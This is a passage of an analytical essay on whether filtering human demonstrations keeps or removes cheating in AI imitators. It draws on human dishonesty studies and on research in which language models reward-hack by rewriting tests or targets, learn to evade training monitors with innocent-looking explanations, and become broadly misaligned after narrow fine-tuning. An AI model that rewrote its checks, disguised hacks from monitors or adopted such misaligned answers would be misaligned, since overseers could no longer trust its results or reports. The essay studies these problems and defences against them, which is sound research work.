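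The largest meta-analysis of such experiments, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), covers 565 of them and supports this explanation. Dishonesty depended on the situation, including the size of the reward and whether a lie affected someone else, and on age and gender. The meta-analysis also found substantial evidence of publication bias, so the published rates of cheating may be wrong. People's rate of dishonesty in everyday conversation is a poor estimate of their rate when they are unsupervised and have something to gain. A developer needs the second rate as the reference for an imitator that handles expense claims.

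### Obedience

Situations can change behavior a great deal. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the 1960s, an experimenter told 40 men to give another person what appeared to be increasingly strong electric shocks. Twenty-six of the men (65%) continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Psychiatrists whom Milgram asked to predict the result expected about one person in 1,000 to do so.

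Later researchers repeated the procedure only up to 150 volts, for ethical reasons. In Jerry Burger's American replication (2009), 70% of participants were ready to continue beyond that point, compared with 82.5% in the Milgram version he copied. In a shortened version by Doliński and colleagues (2017), 90% of 80 Polish participants continued to the end. Some of Milgram's participants suspected that the shocks were fake, which may have made it easier to go on, so the 65% is probably not a precise estimate of how many people would torture a stranger on request.

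Even with that doubt, the psychiatrists were wrong to place the behavior in a tiny tail, because it was typical under those conditions. A developer who used their figure as the human rate would have underestimated it by a factor of 650, a much larger difference than a top-5% filter could make. A typical imitator would obey about as often as the men at Yale did in the same position. AI systems that carry out instructions all day may be in that position more often than most people are.

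### When normal motives lead to disaster

Bostrom's apocalyptic residual explains only some of the ways a new technology could devastate civilization. In his Type-2 vulnerabilities, people with ordinary motives cause the disaster because their situation rewards harmful choices.

One example is a world in which the side that launches nuclear weapons first survives almost unharmed and destroys the other. Each government might then attack out of fear that the other was about to. Bostrom points out that a handful of actors having this power would not be very alarming if only one in a million would use it. With nine nuclear states, as today, the chance that any of them would use it is about nine in a million. But if the incentives were strong enough that half of all normal leaders would strike first, and the nine decided independently, the chance that at least one would strike is 99.8%. Replacing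 them with perfectly typical imitators would not change that probability.

Another of Bostrom's examples comes from the Manhattan Project, whose scientists correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1% chance that an explosion would end all life, and that ruling this out would have taken another ten years. He thinks the project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first, even though none of them would have wanted to destroy the world.

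Harm can also build up from choices that hardly matter individually. Global warming, for example, is a problem only because so many people drive cars and cut down trees. Enough copies of a faithful imitator could add to such a problem just by behaving as people do.

Filtering out malevolent demonstrators doesn't help in these cases. Neither does imitating typical people, because the typical choice is the harmful one. Changing the situation would help, which is why Bostrom concentrates on policing and international governance.

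### Values outside the conditions that formed them

In essays from 2018, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, extended this worry to situations nobody has faced. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs that differ from their training data. Dai argued that human values may have the same weakness, since people acquire them in ordinary life. If AI systems quickly gave people great power, or put them in very unfamiliar situations, their moral development might not keep up. Their values might then no longer apply, or might lead to more or less random judgments.

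One can reply to this argument from analogy that people sometimes adapt well to new circumstances. Most people who gain some power do not become tyrants, and societies have revised their moral views over centuries without collapsing. But those changes were mostly slow, and other people could object along the way. Milgram's participants had neither advantage. They faced an unfamiliar situation for less than an hour while an authority urged them on, and most did something experts had thought almost nobody would do.

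If Dai is right, a perfect imitator of a decent, typical person could still be dangerous if given unprecedented power, because the person would be too. The same concern applies to Cohen and Hutter's premise that very few humans would accept extinction. Developers can avoid part of the problem by giving an imitator only the kinds of authority that many people have held before, under similar supervision, so that those people's past behavior is a fair guide to how the imitator will behave.

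## Does keeping the best performances also keep the cheats?

Keeping the best performances also keeps the cheats if cheating raises the score. Successful people seem to have only slightly worse character than everyone else, or somewhat better. But most filters select pieces of work, not people, and a person of ordinary character can cheat on one piece, so a filter's effect depends mainly on how well dishonest work scores.

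### Selecting on an imperfect score

A developer who wants good work has to rank it by something measurable, such as a reviewer's grade. That measure depends partly on quality and partly on luck, presentation and perhaps cheating. In the simplest model,

score = quality + everything else.

Suppose the two parts are independent, vary equally and follow a bell curve. The top 5% of work by score is then about 1.46 standard deviations above average in quality, and equally far above average in whatever raises a score without improving the work. Only about 40% of the work kept is in the top 5% by quality.

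*Why the tails come apart* (2015) illustrates this pattern with tennis players. Those with the fastest recorded serves are very good, but they are not the best of their time. In the essay's toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated. For every 10 people who are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 500 are three above. None of the 10 is likely to be extremely conscientious too, but a few of the 500 probably are, and they end up richest. If willingness to cheat replaced conscientiousness in this model, the top places would tend to go to people who are both very able and very willing to cheat, ahead of the most able.

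Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to select or control things. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. Each could affect the company that grades its contractors' reports for completeness and clarity:

- **Regressional:** the score contains noise, so the best-scoring reports include some that reviewers happened to like.
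- **Extremal:** the score tracks quality over the usual range but not at the extremes. More complete reports are usually more careful, but a report with no gaps at all may be invented.
- **Causal:** the company acts on the score directly, for example by giving contractors a template that fills every box, and completeness stops indicating care.
- **Adversarial:** contractors learn what reviewers reward and make up the missing measurements.

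Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal effects, so they can occur even in a fixed collection of old reports whose writers never knew about the filter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) connects the extremal effect with typicality. Typical outputs avoid this effect because they lie in the range where people observed the relationship between score and quality, while optimizing too hard selects outputs outside that range.

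How bad the top-ranked performances are depends on how often large scoring errors occur. If the errors follow a bell curve, higher-scoring work is still better on average, but by less than the difference in scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scorers. A developer who tightened the filter would then get worse work.

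Picking the best of n answers with an imperfect scoring model can have the same effect. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which one model's scores served as the "true" quality and other models learned to approximate them from its preferences. As the number of answers grew, true quality sometimes rose and then fell, and sometimes fell from the start. Noisy training labels made the decline worse.

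### How well does dishonest work score?

The original contractor example assumed that all 50 fabricated reports among the 10,000 reached the top 5%. The table varies the chance that a fabricated report does so. Dividing that chance by 5%, the share of all reports kept, gives the change in the last column.

| Chance that a fabricated report reaches the top 5% | Expected number among the 500 kept | Rate of fabrication | Change from 0.5% |
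|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.1% | one-fifth |
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.5% | none |
| 50% | 25 | 5% | 10 times |
| 100% | 50 | 10% | 20 times |

Filtering can therefore reduce fabrication or increase it, depending on what reviewers check. If they recheck measurements and fabricated reports usually fail, two rounds at the 1% pass rate reduce fabrication from 0.5% to 0.02%. If they grade only presentation, fabrication may spread.

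Knowing that cheats score badly on average isn't enough to tell how a filter changes their share. The next table gives the factor by which that share changes, assuming scores follow a bell curve and cheats are too rare to move the cutoff.

| Effect of cheating on scores | Keep top 5% | Keep top 1% | Keep top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises them by one standard deviation | 5.2 | 9.2 | 18 |
| Lowers them by one standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
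| Lowers the average by one standard deviation but doubles the spread | 1.9 | 4.8 | 20 |

The last row might describe contractors who usually fabricate data clumsily but occasionally do it brilliantly. Their work is worse than average, yet a strict filter makes it 20 times as common among the performances it keeps. So the finding that people with darker personalities do somewhat worse at work gives only limited reassurance to a developer who keeps the top 0.1%.

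### Doping among elite athletes

Elite sport selects strongly for performance, and banned drugs can raise performance, so one would expect doping to be common at the top. Doping is hard to measure because few athletes will admit to it. Ulrich and colleagues (*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, 2018) surveyed 2,167 athletes at the 2011 world championships and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games with a method that hides each person's answer.

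Each athlete answers a randomly chosen question, either about doping or about something harmless, such as whether a birthday falls in the first half of the year. Nobody else knows which one it was. Suppose 667 of 1,000 athletes get the doping question, 333 get the birthday question, and 400 in total answer yes. About 167 of those yeses should be about birthdays, so the other 233 come from the 667 athletes asked about doping, a rate of 35%.

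Ulrich and colleagues estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the world championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. They tested how careless or dishonest answers would affect the results and concluded that their estimates were probably not too high.

*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reports much lower estimates from a second survey at the same events. Athletes saw five statements and reported only how many were true. Four statements were about birthdays, each with a 50% chance of being true, and the fifth was about doping, so the average count should be two plus the share of athletes who doped. The resulting estimates were 21.2% at the world championships and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 10% to 33%, and an estimated 32% of the athletes there did not follow the instructions. The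 paper also describes another study in which the two methods gave 12.8% and 55.4% for the same kind of doping question, so much of the gap between the surveys probably comes from the difference in methods.

For a rough comparison, *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* cites an anonymous survey of about 3,000 triathletes, 13% of whom had doped in the past year. Doping at the two events was 0.8 to 4.4 times as common, depending on which elite estimate is used. The two methods also give conflicting results on whether the world championships, presumably the stricter selection, had more doping or less. The surveys are therefore poor evidence that selection made doping more common, though they are good evidence that it is far from rare at the top.

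Journalists obtained leaked results of 12,000 blood tests from 5,000 competitors in elite athletics, according to DW's *WADA investigates sweeping doping allegations* (2015). The results included 800 suspicious cases, or about 16% of the athletes if each case was a different person. Athletes with suspicious results had won 146 endurance medals at the Olympics and world championships, 55 of them gold, which was about a third of the total. Their share of the medals was therefore roughly double their share of all tested athletes.

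This is what we would expect if doping helps people win, but the comparison is rough. One athlete can win several medals, and officials may test winners more often, which gives winners more chances of an abnormal result. The World Anti-Doping Agency also warned that test data from before 2009 could not prove doping.

Success may also lead to doping, for instance because better athletes meet coaches who offer drugs. The direction of cause matters for deciding whom to blame, but an imitator trained on medalists learns their rate of doping either way.

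Bernard Madoff's fund reported steady gains for years, in good markets and bad, while paying old investors with new investors' money. It would have been near the top of a ranking of funds by how rarely they lost money, because invented returns need not include bad months. This case shows how fraud can reach the top of a ranking, but we can't tell from one case how often that happens.

### When a language model passes its tests by cheating

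With language models, researchers can count the cheats before and after a filter. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models some numbers to combine into an expression that equals a target, along with the program that tests the answer. A model could pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test. The last two are forms of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task.

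They collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of those were hacks. Every hack passed, but so did almost every honest attempt, so the filter can have raised the share of hacks by a factor of only about 1.03.

The later training had a much larger effect. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned other models on the passing attempts, then applied reinforcement learning with the test result as the main reward. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack. After fine-tuning on the 1.2% mixture, several of the others learned to hack too, and one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacked 96% of the time. It almost always rewrote the test, a method it had seen in the fine-tuning data. A smaller model that learned to hack without the fine-tuning changed the target instead. Some models still mostly did not hack, and Llama-3.1-8B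 hardly hacked at all.

o4-mini hacked when it could not find a solution. This is a counterexample to the idea that top performers are more likely to cheat, since a solver who finds the answer has less reason to. Selecting for real skill should then reduce cheating, but a filter that checks only whether the test passes can't distinguish skill from tampering. The problem is worst on hard tasks. If 90 of 100 attempts at an easy puzzle succeed honestly and one is a hack, hacks make up 1.1% of the passes. If one attempt at a hard puzzle succeeds honestly and five are hacks, they make up 83%.

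In this experiment, removing every hack before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other treatment.

### Honest answers that still taught cheating

Perfect filtering doesn't always work. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems with several tests, one of which was incorrect. To pass every test, the model had to add a special case that returned the wrong answer for the incorrect one.

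They first told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it did so 28% of the time. They drew 10 answers per problem, selected ones without hacks, and used another model to catch any that remained. They also checked the data by hand and removed two or three hacks the other model had missed. This left 146 examples, all with honest code. Finally, they deleted the instruction that encouraged hacking and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the examples with only the ordinary request as the prompt.

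After fine-tuning, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When Azarbal and colleagues kept the instruction in the training examples, hacking decreased. The increase therefore came from combining the filtered answers with a different prompt, not from filtering alone.

The likely explanation is the reasoning the model wrote before its code. The model mentioned the tests in half of the 146 examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considered working around the error, decided to write the correct logic first, and stopped there. The filter kept this example because the code was honest, but fine-tuning also made the reasoning more likely, and the same reasoning could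 end in a hack on another problem.

Filtering on outcomes also keeps whatever came with the good outcomes. The original instruction had made thoughts about tests more common, and removing the hacks left many of those thoughts in place. Human records could have a similar problem. If contractors worked under pressure to please reviewers, their honest reports might come with notes about what reviewers want to see, and an imitator would learn both without learning about the pressure.

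Azarbal and colleagues also trained other models on the same data to test whether the examples carried hidden statistical traces that affect only the model that wrote them. Hacking increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, where it had started high. But in every model, hacking ended up higher than when the instruction stayed in the training examples, so hidden traces can't be the whole explanation.

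The result is narrower than the title suggests. It comes from one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and Azarbal and colleagues said this mechanism almost certainly isn't why leading models hack today. One reader proposed testing the explanation directly by training on the code without the reasoning. The researchers agreed this would be valuable but had not done it.

Later experiments did not swap prompts, so they neither replicate nor refute the finding, but they help locate the problem. *Steering RL Training* (2025), a study of ways to prevent hacking, used Qwen3-4B and programming problems in which the model could overwrite the function that tested its code. The model tried this 0.09% of the time before training and hacked 79% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers dropped every answer that passed only because of tampering, the rate still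 rose to 0.9%. The filter kept correct answers that also overwrote the test, and those became more common. Penalizing hacks instead of dropping them kept the rate at about zero.

These findings are compatible with Khalifa and colleagues' success, because nobody had encouraged o4-mini to hack, and its honest attempts probably contained little reasoning about hacking. A filter for cheating seems to work best when the examples it keeps are honest in their reasoning as well as their results.

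### What a second filter for integrity can remove

One remedy is to check the best work for cheating before training on it. In the worst case of the contractor example, the first filter leaves 50 fabricated reports among 500. An auditor who catches 90% of them, and never accuses an honest contractor, leaves five fabricated reports among the remaining 455. That is 1.1%, more than twice the 0.5% rate among all contractors. To bring the rate back to or below 0.5%, the auditor would have to catch at least 48 of the 50.

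The audit has selected the five remaining fabrications for being hard to detect. If they share a method that the auditor can't recognize, an imitator will learn that method. About 110 of its next 10,000 reports would contain fabricated data. If all of those reached the top 5%, they would make up 22% of the next training set, and the same auditor would catch none of them.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found a similar weakness in monitors that penalized a model for hacking during training. Most runs still ended in hacking, and the model learned to evade the monitors, for example by adding explanations that made a hack look innocent. Simulated monitors that made mistakes at random did as well or better, even when they were less accurate, because their mistakes had no pattern for the model to learn.

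Real audits can be much weaker. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a review, notes that official drug tests were positive for only 0.5% of athletes at the world championships and 3.6% at the other athletics event. If 43.6% of athletes at the world championships had doped, removing everyone who tested positive would have lowered the rate only to about 43.3%. With the lower estimate of 21.2%, the rate would have fallen to about 20.8%.

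A weak second filter may also fail to stop a model from getting worse. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports an experiment that kept only responses with correct final answers, then tried to remove the hacks among them. Retraining lowered the model's true accuracy from 19.6% to between 15% and 16% when the detector was weak or the removal was random, but raised it when the detector was better.

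An audit also needs information that the original score did not contain. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a version of this for models trained on a checking program's verdicts. If a hack and a correct answer both pass, the answers, the verdicts and the model's internal changes during training can't show which one is the hack. An auditor has to rerun the measurements, inspect the code or get evidence from elsewhere.

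Developers can also make cheating score badly, which moves the company to a better row of the contractor table. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing a model's code in a separate environment, so that changes the model made to its own workspace could not directly affect the test. The developers also deleted files that might reveal the solution, and used a second model to give zero reward to passing answers it classified as hacks.

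An integrity filter can therefore remove cheating that somebody can recognize, which was enough in *Countdown-Code*. It misses cheating that looks like good work, and dishonest reasoning that happened to end in an honest result. It also affects only what a model learns from the filtered data. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on data with every identified hack removed. When a prompt encouraged the model to hack, it did so about 30% of the time, the same as before fine-tuning.

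## Can an imitator be typical in conduct and exceptional in skill?

Developers who keep the best performances want the system to match the most skilled humans, but they would like its honesty, restraint and appetite for risk to stay typical or better. An integrity filter is one attempt to combine the two.

To state the compromise exactly, describe each piece of behavior by the skill s that it shows and the conduct c that goes with it, such as honest or falsified record-keeping. The probability of both is the probability of the skill times the probability of the conduct given that skill. The probability ratio therefore splits into a skill factor and a conduct factor:

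M(s, c)/H(s, c) = [M(s)/H(s)] × [M(c given s)/H(c given s)].

The compromise leaves the skill factor free and caps the conduct factor:

M(c given s) ≤ k × H(c given s).

The imitator must be no more than k times as likely as equally skilled people to engage in any given kind of conduct. A developer who wants better-than-typical conduct can set k below 1 for harmful acts.

A single cap on the whole ratio is much looser. Suppose a system always works at a level that people reach once in 1,000 attempts, so its skill factor is 1,000. Under an overall cap of 20,000, its conduct factor could be as high as 20, so it could always commit an act that 5% of equally skilled people commit. A 10-nat limit on total KL divergence has the same flaw. Skill would take up 6.9 nats, and the other 3.1 would let the system always commit an act that one in 22 equally skilled people commits.

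### Typical of people, of surgeons, or of the ten best surgeons?

The effect of limiting an imitator to typical conduct depends on whose conduct counts as typical. Most people would refuse to cut a patient open, so a surgical system limited to their conduct would never operate. It could be compared with surgeons instead, but they differ in skill, and their skill affects what they ought to do.

In an invented example, 10% of patients with some condition die without an operation. With one, 20% die if the surgeon is ordinary and 2% if the surgeon is one of the ten best. Ordinary surgeons operate in 5% of cases and the ten best in 80%. A system with the skill of the ten best could copy either group's rate of operating. Out of 1,000 patients, about 36 would die if it operated on 80% of them, and about 96 if it operated on 5%.

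The ordinary surgeons decline because the operation would usually make their patients worse off, not because they are more restrained in any sense worth copying. A bound on conduct should therefore apply to the risk that surgeons accept on a patient's behalf rather than to how often they operate.

Comparing the system only with the ten best surgeons creates a different problem, because ten people are too few to estimate a rate of misconduct. If none of them has ever falsified a record, the true rate among surgeons that skilled could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. If none of 10,000 surgeons had done so, the upper limit would be 0.03%. The most skilled people may also behave worse than others. A system typical of athletes at the 2011 world championships would dope between 21% and 44% of the time, depending on which survey is right.

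A developer can compare different kinds of conduct with different populations. Surgical skill doesn't make falsifying a record more acceptable, so the standard for honesty can come from all surgeons or from people in general. Decisions that properly depend on skill need to be compared with those of people who have that skill.

### Reasons to expect skill and conduct to separate, or not

Conjecture took the optimistic view that developers could largely factor out emotions, values and desires. The company called these "mostly contingent" and observed that people can direct their abilities at almost anything. Speedrunners put enormous effort into finishing video games slightly faster, and workers do all kinds of tasks for pay.

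The examples show that one skill can serve many goals. They are weaker evidence that conduct would stay good after the separation, because the speedrunner still has a conscience and a reputation. A surgeon without emotions might operate just as well, but guilt and sympathy may be part of why surgeons admit mistakes.

For ordinary imitators, the answer depends on what a system learns from the writing of millions of people. There are several rough hypotheses:

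- **Many separate people.** The system has something like a model of each person or subculture and uses whichever fits the prompt. Fine-tuning can then do little more than switch to a slightly different human, whose skill and conduct come together.
- **One latent "kind of person."** The system infers what kind of person is writing, and this determines knowledge, attitudes and abilities together. Training for a surgeon's skill would also bring whatever usually accompanies it in text.
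- **One superhuman reasoner with learned restrictions.** The system has a single, very capable way of reasoning, plus restrictions that make it write like particular, less capable people. Fine-tuning could quickly remove the restrictions on ability. If honesty and restraint are also learned restrictions, they might disappear too.
- **A reasoner about writers.** The system works out what somebody with given knowledge and attitudes would write. It could then portray combinations that never occurred in the data, such as a surgeon better than any alive who is as honest as most people.

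The last possibility is the most favorable to the compromise. All four are speculative, and a real model might combine them.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues for something close to the "kind of person" hypothesis. On this account, a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pre-training, and later training mostly refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.

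Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the assistant is malicious and a 99% probability that it is helpful. A malicious assistant slips a security flaw into code half the time, and a helpful one does so by mistake 1% of the time. One flawed example raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. But if the user asked for flawed code, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the probability of malice stays at 1%.

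If this is right, a developer can train for skill safely only if the examples of skilled work don't also suggest a bad character. Training on brilliant, honest work would be fine, but a few hidden shortcuts in that work might make it unsafe.

### Experiments on whether one trait moves others

The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of misconduct makes it misbehave in many unrelated ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that nobody had asked for. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of questions unrelated to coding, while the original model gave none. The rate was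 about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

The controls support the idea that examples act as evidence of character. Training on secure code did not lead to similar misalignment, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. They also found a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

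The correct-advice result is encouraging for the compromise because it shows that training on good work need not harm conduct. But that work showed ordinary competence, not exceptional skill.

Emergent misalignment is also less common than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers chose the eight questions behind the 20% figure after seeing the results, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions selected in advance. They repeated the insecure-code training on 12 open models and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

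They also found that models usually learned the task before their wider behavior changed. In the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, the last saved version without a significant change had learned 93% of the task on average, although one had learned only 75%. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would help, because their model kept improving at the task after misalignment appeared. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules, but no strong run fit the training data as well while keeping better broad alignment. These results are compatible if a model can learn most of a narrow skill, but not the last part, without the misconduct.

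Several experiments changed models' conduct with little effect on their measured ability. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a malicious character barely changed scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes training that made models more risk-averse and kept their average scores on a corrected version of MMLU within 1.5 percentage points of the original models' scores. The largest consistent side effect was a stronger preference for sooner rewards. A developer could therefore adjust a model's appetite for risk without much loss of skill, but would need to check for changes in patience.

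Conduct and skill can also depend on which model rewrites the training examples. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a small model acquired a trait more strongly from examples rewritten by another model, but kept more of its ability to answer difficult science questions when it rewrote the examples itself.

Traits that sound harmless can affect honesty. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to answer more warmly. Their error rate on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user expressed a false belief. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except in the smallest model. Training on cold, direct answers did not cause a similar rise in errors. Ibrahim and colleagues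 suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, and that models learn the two habits together.

These experiments mostly changed conduct and measured whether skill survived. The compromise requires a large gain in skill with no change in conduct, which they tested much less. Why misconduct spreads is also unsettled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the competing accounts rest on different models and data, so nobody can yet test them against one another.

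### Ways to impose the bound

The most direct method is to cap the conduct factor. This requires labeling the conduct in each demonstration and estimating how common it is among people of each skill level. The cap also has to apply to whole trajectories, because small departures at each step multiply.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested a cap on activity inside the network instead. The researchers had three models play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and recorded their internal activity. Between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, which suggests that many traits move together. The main dimension ran from fantastical characters to ones that resemble the usual assistant.

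In two of the models, Lu and colleagues then pushed the activity back whenever it fell below the assistant's typical value on this dimension. Harmful answers to role-play prompts designed to elicit them fell by nearly 60%, and overall performance on four tests of ability did not drop. This comes close to the compromise because it restricts character without reducing skill, but the standard was the model's usual behavior rather than people's.

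A method that takes less work is to discard the highest-scoring demonstrations as well as the lower-scoring ones, because lucky errors and successful frauds may be most concentrated among the best scores. In the contractor example, 0.5% of reports contain fabricated data. The table compares keeping the top 5% of all reports with keeping only those between the 95th and 99th percentiles. The first two rows assume that scores follow a bell curve.

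| How fabricated reports score | Fabrication rate in the top 5% | Rate without the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation higher than honest ones | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| One standard deviation lower on average, with twice the spread | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| All in the top 5%, spread evenly | 10% | 10% |
| All in the top 1% | 10% | 0% |

Discarding the top 1% of reports therefore helps a lot only if cheating reports are concentrated there. It lowers the mean score of the honest reports kept only slightly, from 2.06 standard deviations above average to 1.91, but it removes the best honest work, which may include ideas that appear nowhere else. It doesn't necessarily cap the imitator's skill at the 99th percentile, because imitators can outperform their demonstrators, as the Maia chess models did.

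The remaining method is to select for skill and conduct separately, using different evidence for each. For example, a hospital could rank surgeons by their patients' survival and check their honesty by comparing their notes with video. This avoids rewarding dishonesty that improves the skill score, but a filter can remove only what it detects. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an extreme case, in which a misaligned model produced sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any sequence containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned. This is a warning mainly for developers who filter a model's output, since human records may carry no such signals.

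Developers can also train a model for skill first and good conduct afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a repair can be incomplete. After training on up to 10,000 examples of good conduct, the models passed the standard questions but could still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original coding tasks.

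Mixing good and bad examples had a similar effect. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was good conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary conditions. When the prompt asked for an answer as Python code, the rate was 22.3%.

### Tasks that no human has done

A system limited to plans that people are likely to produce probably can't cure cancer, which is a decisive objection to a tight cap on the whole probability ratio.

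The best reply is that only the plan's ideas have to be improbable. A cure for cancer may need a chemical insight that people would have once in a billion attempts, which would make the skill factor a billion. The cure doesn't obviously require falsifying trial results or experimenting on people without their consent, so the conduct factor could stay near 1. Most past breakthroughs required unusual thinking from people who otherwise behaved normally.

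The reply works less well the further the task is from human experience. If no one has ever been able to release an engineered virus that spreads a vaccine, there is no record of how often people with that ability use it. A developer would have to describe the act more generally, for example as taking an irreversible risk on behalf of people who haven't agreed to it, and compare it with other acts of that kind, but people can disagree about which description fits. For such decisions, it seems safer for the system to ask a person, as the pessimistic imitator does when its models' predictions differ.

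### How to check that conduct is typical

One test uses a reference model, a separate imitator of human behavior, to calculate how likely people would be to produce the system's outputs. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) measured warmth this way in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of their study. They used GPT-2, an older model, to compare how likely a text was after "The friend said" and after "The stranger said."

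A high likelihood doesn't mean that behavior is typical. At the amber light, a system that always brakes would get a better average likelihood than human drivers do, because it never does anything rare. A system can also match the human average without behaving typically. Human drivers have an average penalty of 0.71 nats, and so does a system that brakes 94.6% of the time and runs the red light the other 5.4%, which is 54 times as often as people do. The tester therefore has to compare how often each kind of conduct occurs. Even then, the reference model may be wrong about rare acts.

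Another test is to train a classifier to distinguish the system's behavior from human behavior. If the classifier is ideal and sees equal numbers of examples from both, its estimates give the ratio between the system's probability of producing an output and a human's. For example, if it gives a 95% chance that an output came from the system, the system is 19 times as likely as a human to produce that output.

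A classifier may detect irrelevant differences, such as a habit of starting every answer with the same word. It would also flag exceptional skill, which the compromise allows. A fair test would therefore compare the system with people who do equally good work and show the classifier only descriptions of conduct. Even then, a classifier can miss acts so rare that its training examples contain few or none.

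Human judges can consider context and motives, but they may miss faults that take expertise to see, such as a security flaw in working code. A warm manner can also sway them. In the 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people rated the warm models' answers as warmer, and those models made more mistakes. Judges who see one conversation at a time also can't detect a pattern across thousands. Marks and colleagues describe a possible system that switches between personas to keep users engaged, although none of the personas has that goal. Each conversation with such a system might look human.

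All three tests depend on the situations the testers choose. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. None of the models gave misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but the trained GPT-4o gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A tester who didn't know about the recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

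The AI company Anthropic acknowledged a similar gap after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests aimed at the behavior, including a hacking exercise whose faulty setup leaves no permitted solution. This exercise measures how often a system breaks the rules when it can't succeed within them. To find out whether that rate is typical, testers would also have to give the exercise to equally skilled people.
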